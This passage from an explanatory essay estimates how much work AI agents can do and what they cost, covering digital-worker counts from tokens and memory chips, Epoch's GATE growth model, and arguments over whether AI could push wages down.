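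The 65% is not an acceptance rate either, so it can't serve as p in the break-even formula. Epoch would have rejected or revised each of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The useful comparison is between the time needed to check and repair an agent's draft and the time needed to do the task from scratch. A draft that meets two-thirds of the requirements might save most of the work or, as with Ho's article, none of it.

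Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that task. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once agents master them, the test's average score will understate how much of Epoch's work agents can do.

The six models that Hong tested in November also fell short, including the top two on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch is a small research organisation that judges the work by its own taste, so a firm with more routine work could get much better results. But for these tasks, a member of staff would still have had to finish the drafts even if they had cost nothing.

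Research can also involve large costs besides inference. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. A cost ratio based only on the agent's tokens would leave out the cost of those experiments.

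### Paying for AI as well as a salary

An agent that can't finish a job alone may still save a worker time. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for training AI models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

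At $60 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $216, so an employer could pay up to that much more for the newer model on such a project. The pilot included only one task. It compared two AI models with each other, so it can't show how much either saved compared with working without AI. An employer would also still have to pay the people using the models.

In October, Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding was rising rapidly. In November, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, enough to pay for 40 hours of human work at $60 an hour. OpenAI runs its own models, so its actual cost is probably lower.

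The $2,400 measures how much AI each researcher uses, and some of it pays for failed attempts or for experiments that nobody would have hired a person to run. It therefore doesn't show that each researcher's AI replaces five people working eight-hour days. OpenAI also pays the researcher's salary. Showing replacement would require evidence that the company now needs fewer paid hours for the same amount of research.

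The spending can still be worthwhile. Suppose a researcher costs OpenAI $4,000 a day, including overheads. An extra $2,400 of AI pays for itself if it makes the researcher's output at least 60% more valuable. OpenAI might then want to hire more researchers, because each would be worth more to the company.

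## How much human work could the world's AI chips do, and what would happen to wages?

The effect of AI agents on wages depends on what each task costs and on how many agents can work at once, which is limited by the supply of chips. Epoch has estimated that number in two ways, from the tokens that OpenAI's models generate and from the memory chips that manufacturers will ship by the end of 2027.

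### Converting tokens into workers

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) asked how many full-time people OpenAI's hardware could match on tasks that its models could already do. They called each person's worth of output a digital worker:

**digital workers = tokens generated per day / tokens equal to one person's working day**

The researchers estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. The first used computing capacity. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for inference, enough for roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, so these chips could produce between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second used ChatGPT's traffic of about 4 billion messages a day. The researchers assumed that messages averaged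 4,000 tokens and added a quarter for other software that runs on OpenAI's models, for a total of 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two methods gave a median estimate of 19 trillion.

It is much harder to say how many tokens equal a day of human work. The researchers put the speed of human thought at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, but a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. So they also used METR's software tasks, where GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. In older estimates, other researchers divided computing power by that of a human brain.

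| What counts as one person's work | Digital workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens a day (speed of thought) | about 80 million |
| 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day (METR's tasks) | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second (the brain) | about 100,000 |

Denain and colleagues used the first two methods to estimate a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that range is about 750 times the bottom, so the median is only a rough guide.

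They also estimated from METR's tasks that an hour-long task would cost $1 to $10 in inference at $10 per million output tokens, while an engineer might earn $50 to $100 for it. Like the 3% cost ratio for successful runs, this estimate leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking the work.

Seven million digital workers would outnumber the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer, but the world's working population is about two orders of magnitude larger. They would matter more if OpenAI assigned them all to AI research, because the leading labs together employ only about 10,000 people. Even then, the larger team might not work proportionally faster. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell argued that progress could depend on how well the work can be divided among millions of virtual researchers and coordinated, and how well their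 results can be recombined.

### From memory chips to agents

Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. Epoch AI found that four chip designers used more than 90% of the supply, by value, in 2025, and expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Jason Li therefore started with high-bandwidth memory when estimating how many agents the world could run.

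*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises Li's estimate of how many AI agents could run at once, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. Li projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027, worked out how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 they could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. The result was 33 million to 171 million agents on frontier models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. Delays in building data centres could mean these numbers are reached later.

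A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40 of them, so one agent that never stops covers 4.2 full-time schedules:

- 33 million × 168/40 ≈ 140 million schedules
- 171 million × 168/40 ≈ 720 million schedules

The cheaper model would cover about 8 billion. For comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

The summary gives no price per agent-hour, but we can estimate one from its revenue figures. Li and Bye calculate that AI companies would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year if only a fifth of the computing power earned money at current list prices. A fifth of the 33 million to 171 million agents would work about 58 billion to 300 billion hours a year. Dividing the low revenue by the low hours gives about $45 an hour, and dividing the high revenue by the high hours gives about $18. If the low figure for one goes with the high figure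 for the other, the price could be anywhere from $9 to $92.

An agent-hour can be worth much more or much less than an hour of human work. If an agent that costs $45 an hour takes 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours, it costs $15, or $7.50 for each human hour it replaces. If the same agent spends eight hours on an unusable draft, it costs $360 and replaces no human work. Many current agents would fail this way on work like Epoch's, where no model has met the standard for employees.

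Someone also has to check the work. In the earlier invented example, a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each attempt at a two-hour task. If agents worked at human speed, 140 million full-time schedules of such attempts would need 17.5 million full-time reviewers. 720 million schedules would need 90 million reviewers, nearly the number of knowledge workers in the United States. Faster agents would need more reviewers because they would make more attempts in the same time.

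Demand is uncertain too. If the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027, well short of what Li and Bye's estimate implies, so there could be a glut of agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity for running agents had grown much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. But Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) points to a shortage. It estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold, which could raise the price of the best models. The demand figure relies on imperfect proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes.

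### How GATE connects chips to the economy

Neither estimate covers how all this labour would affect output or pay. Epoch built the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in *GATE* (2025), to study those effects. Users can change its assumptions on a public website. The model has three parts, and the output of the last one pays for more investment in the first.

The first part turns investment into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. H is the number of operations a year that a dollar of hardware can perform, and S is the number of effective operations that each real one is worth. A unit of effective compute therefore costs:

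**1 / (H × S)**

An H100 costs about $30,000 and performs about 3 × 10²² operations a year, so H is about 10¹⁸ operations a year per dollar. If researchers double S, every installed chip becomes twice as useful, whereas better hardware helps only those who buy new chips.

H and S improve when firms spend money on research. For hardware, the yearly growth rate is:

**growth of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ**

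R is research spending, θ sets how productive research is overall, and λ sets how strongly growth responds to more money. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Software follows the same equation with its own parameter values. The full model also includes physical limits on both kinds of progress and costs that rise when the industry tries to expand too quickly.

Developers can use effective compute to train a more capable model or to run an existing one for longer. GATE lets one partly replace the other:

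**capability = training compute × ι^(1/m)**

Here ι is how many times more inference a task gets, and m is usually between 1 and 2. If m = 2, a model trained with 10³⁰ operations and given 100 times the inference performs as though it had been trained with 10³¹ operations. Extra inference can substitute for training only up to a limit, beyond which harder tasks require a larger training run.

The second part of GATE turns effective compute into labour. As AI becomes more capable, it can do a larger share of tasks. For those tasks, GATE calculates the number of digital workers by dividing the compute available for inference by the compute needed to produce one worker's output. This resembles the OpenAI calculation, except that the compute needed can differ from task to task.

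In the third part, the economy combines human and digital labour with capital, such as buildings and machines, and optionally with a resource in fixed supply, such as land. Tasks can complement one another, so progress on some turns the rest into bottlenecks. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs someone to perform the operations.

GATE calculates what a benevolent planner would invest to give a typical household the most valuable consumption over time, rather than simulating competing companies. By default, the planner knows how AI will develop. A fast-growth scenario therefore describes what would be worth doing under the user's assumptions. Real investors don't know whether the technology will work, so they would probably spend less. An optional setting adds that uncertainty to the model.

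### Why wages can rise before they fall

A simple invented economy shows how complementary tasks affect pay. It has many equally important tasks, and at first one person does each. Effective labour is one divided by the average, across tasks, of 1/(workers on the task), so a task with few workers limits the whole economy. AI then adds ten digital workers for every person. They can do only some of the tasks, and all the people move to the others. Labour initially receives 60% of income, and the wage is what one more person would add to output. All figures are multiples of the starting level.

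| Share of tasks AI can do | Effective labour | Wage if capital grows in step with labour | Wage if capital stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Wages rise at first because people do the tasks that limit production. As AI takes over more tasks, people move into the few that remain, and each extra worker there adds less. When AI can do 100% of tasks, each person is one of eleven workers who can do the same work.

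The last tenth of the tasks matters far more with 1,000 digital workers per person. Even with fixed capital, the wage rises to 14 times its starting level if AI can do 90% of tasks, but falls to 6% of that level if AI can do them all. The number of agents is therefore of little use for predicting wages unless one also knows whether any important work still requires a person.

The example assumes that people can change jobs freely, which is one of the two extremes in *GATE*. In the other, workers whose tasks AI takes over leave the labour force for good. If that happened in the example at 90% automation, with ten digital workers per original worker and capital growing in step, the remaining tenth of workers would earn about 30 times their old wage and everyone else would earn nothing. Reality is probably somewhere between the two. In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults by Epoch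 AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said AI now did work they had once handed to a coworker or contractor. It is unclear from the survey whether those coworkers and contractors found other work.

The paper lists several omissions that affect its wage projections. GATE has a fixed list of tasks, so it can't show people moving into new kinds of work, as they have after past waves of automation. It doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, although chips alone can't do manual work. It also leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, which would raise output and might raise pay, and shortages of training data, which could delay automation.

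### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett, one of GATE's authors, set out a pessimistic argument in the Gradient Updates post *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which here means AI that can do essentially any job a person can. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes a full substitute for human labour.
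2. Companies can add AI workers far faster than the human population grows.
3. Factories, machines and other capital grow more slowly than the number of AI workers, so each additional worker, human or artificial, adds less to output.
4. New technology doesn't raise the value of labour enough to make up for this.

Wages then fall, and they can fall below what a person needs to survive. In the hypothetical economy with full automation, fixed capital and 1,000 digital workers per person, a wage of $60 an hour would drop to less than $4. Output would still grow enormously. Barnett pointed out that people could live well on income from investments or government payments even if their labour was worth very little.

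The premise that AI can fully substitute for human workers is the hardest to accept. If customers insist on human carers, judges or musicians, AI can't take over those jobs, and they could pay very well. The premise that AI labour will grow is easier to accept, since inference capacity has been multiplying each year while the human population barely grows.

Capital could plausibly grow slowly for a few years, because power stations and factories take time to build. Over a longer period, AI and robots might build them quickly enough for capital to keep up. The wage in the invented economy would then return to its starting level, unless land or raw materials became the new limit.

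Barnett's view of technology is the hardest to assess. To cancel the fall from $60 to under $4, new technology would have to make each worker about 16 times as productive. That would be extraordinary today, but millions of AI researchers might achieve it.

In April 2025, a month after the GATE paper came out, Barnett and two of its other authors, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, launched Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the idea that automation will be hugely valuable. GATE's equations are public, though, so readers can test its assumptions.

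### What comparative advantage can guarantee

Economists often answer such fears with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI could do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, but the same computing power would earn $500 in drug research. Nobody would use that computing power for bookkeeping for less than $500, so the bookkeeper would still have a job and could charge up to $500 for the hour.

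This depends on computing power being scarce. If companies build so many chips that the next best use of that computing power earns only 50 cents, the bookkeeper can charge no more than 50 cents. Comparative advantage means people still have something to sell, but it doesn't set a minimum price for it.

People could in principle ignore the AI economy and keep trading with one another at their old wages, but only if they had access to the same land, energy and machines as before. If AI companies outbid them for these, they could no longer fall back on the old economy.

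*We Won't Be Missed* (2025), by the economist Pascual Restrepo, works out what happens to wages when AI can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps expanding. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. The economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Their wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Labour's share of total income approaches zero, because computing power keeps growing while the number of people doesn't.

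Unlike in Barnett's argument, where wages keep falling towards nothing, here they settle at a level that depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a person and what that power could earn elsewhere. Both quantities are very uncertain. If AI needed only the brain's estimated 10¹⁵ operations a second, one H100 running at its full rated speed could replace a worker. Spread over four years of continuous use, its $30,000 price comes to 86 cents an hour, before electricity and buildings. Denain and colleagues assume that chips achieve only 5% to 30% of their rated speed during inference, which raises the cost to between about $3 and $17 an hour. A person could live on a wage of $17 an hour in many countries, but not on 86 cents an hour in a rich one.

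A lasting chip shortage would push these figures up, because owners could rent out their chips for much more than they cost. That would protect wages but make agents more expensive for employers. If chips become abundant, most income will go to whoever owns them. *Controlling the capital after AGI*, a June 2026 Epoch AI newsletter by Trammell and Ho, classifies proposals for sharing that income.
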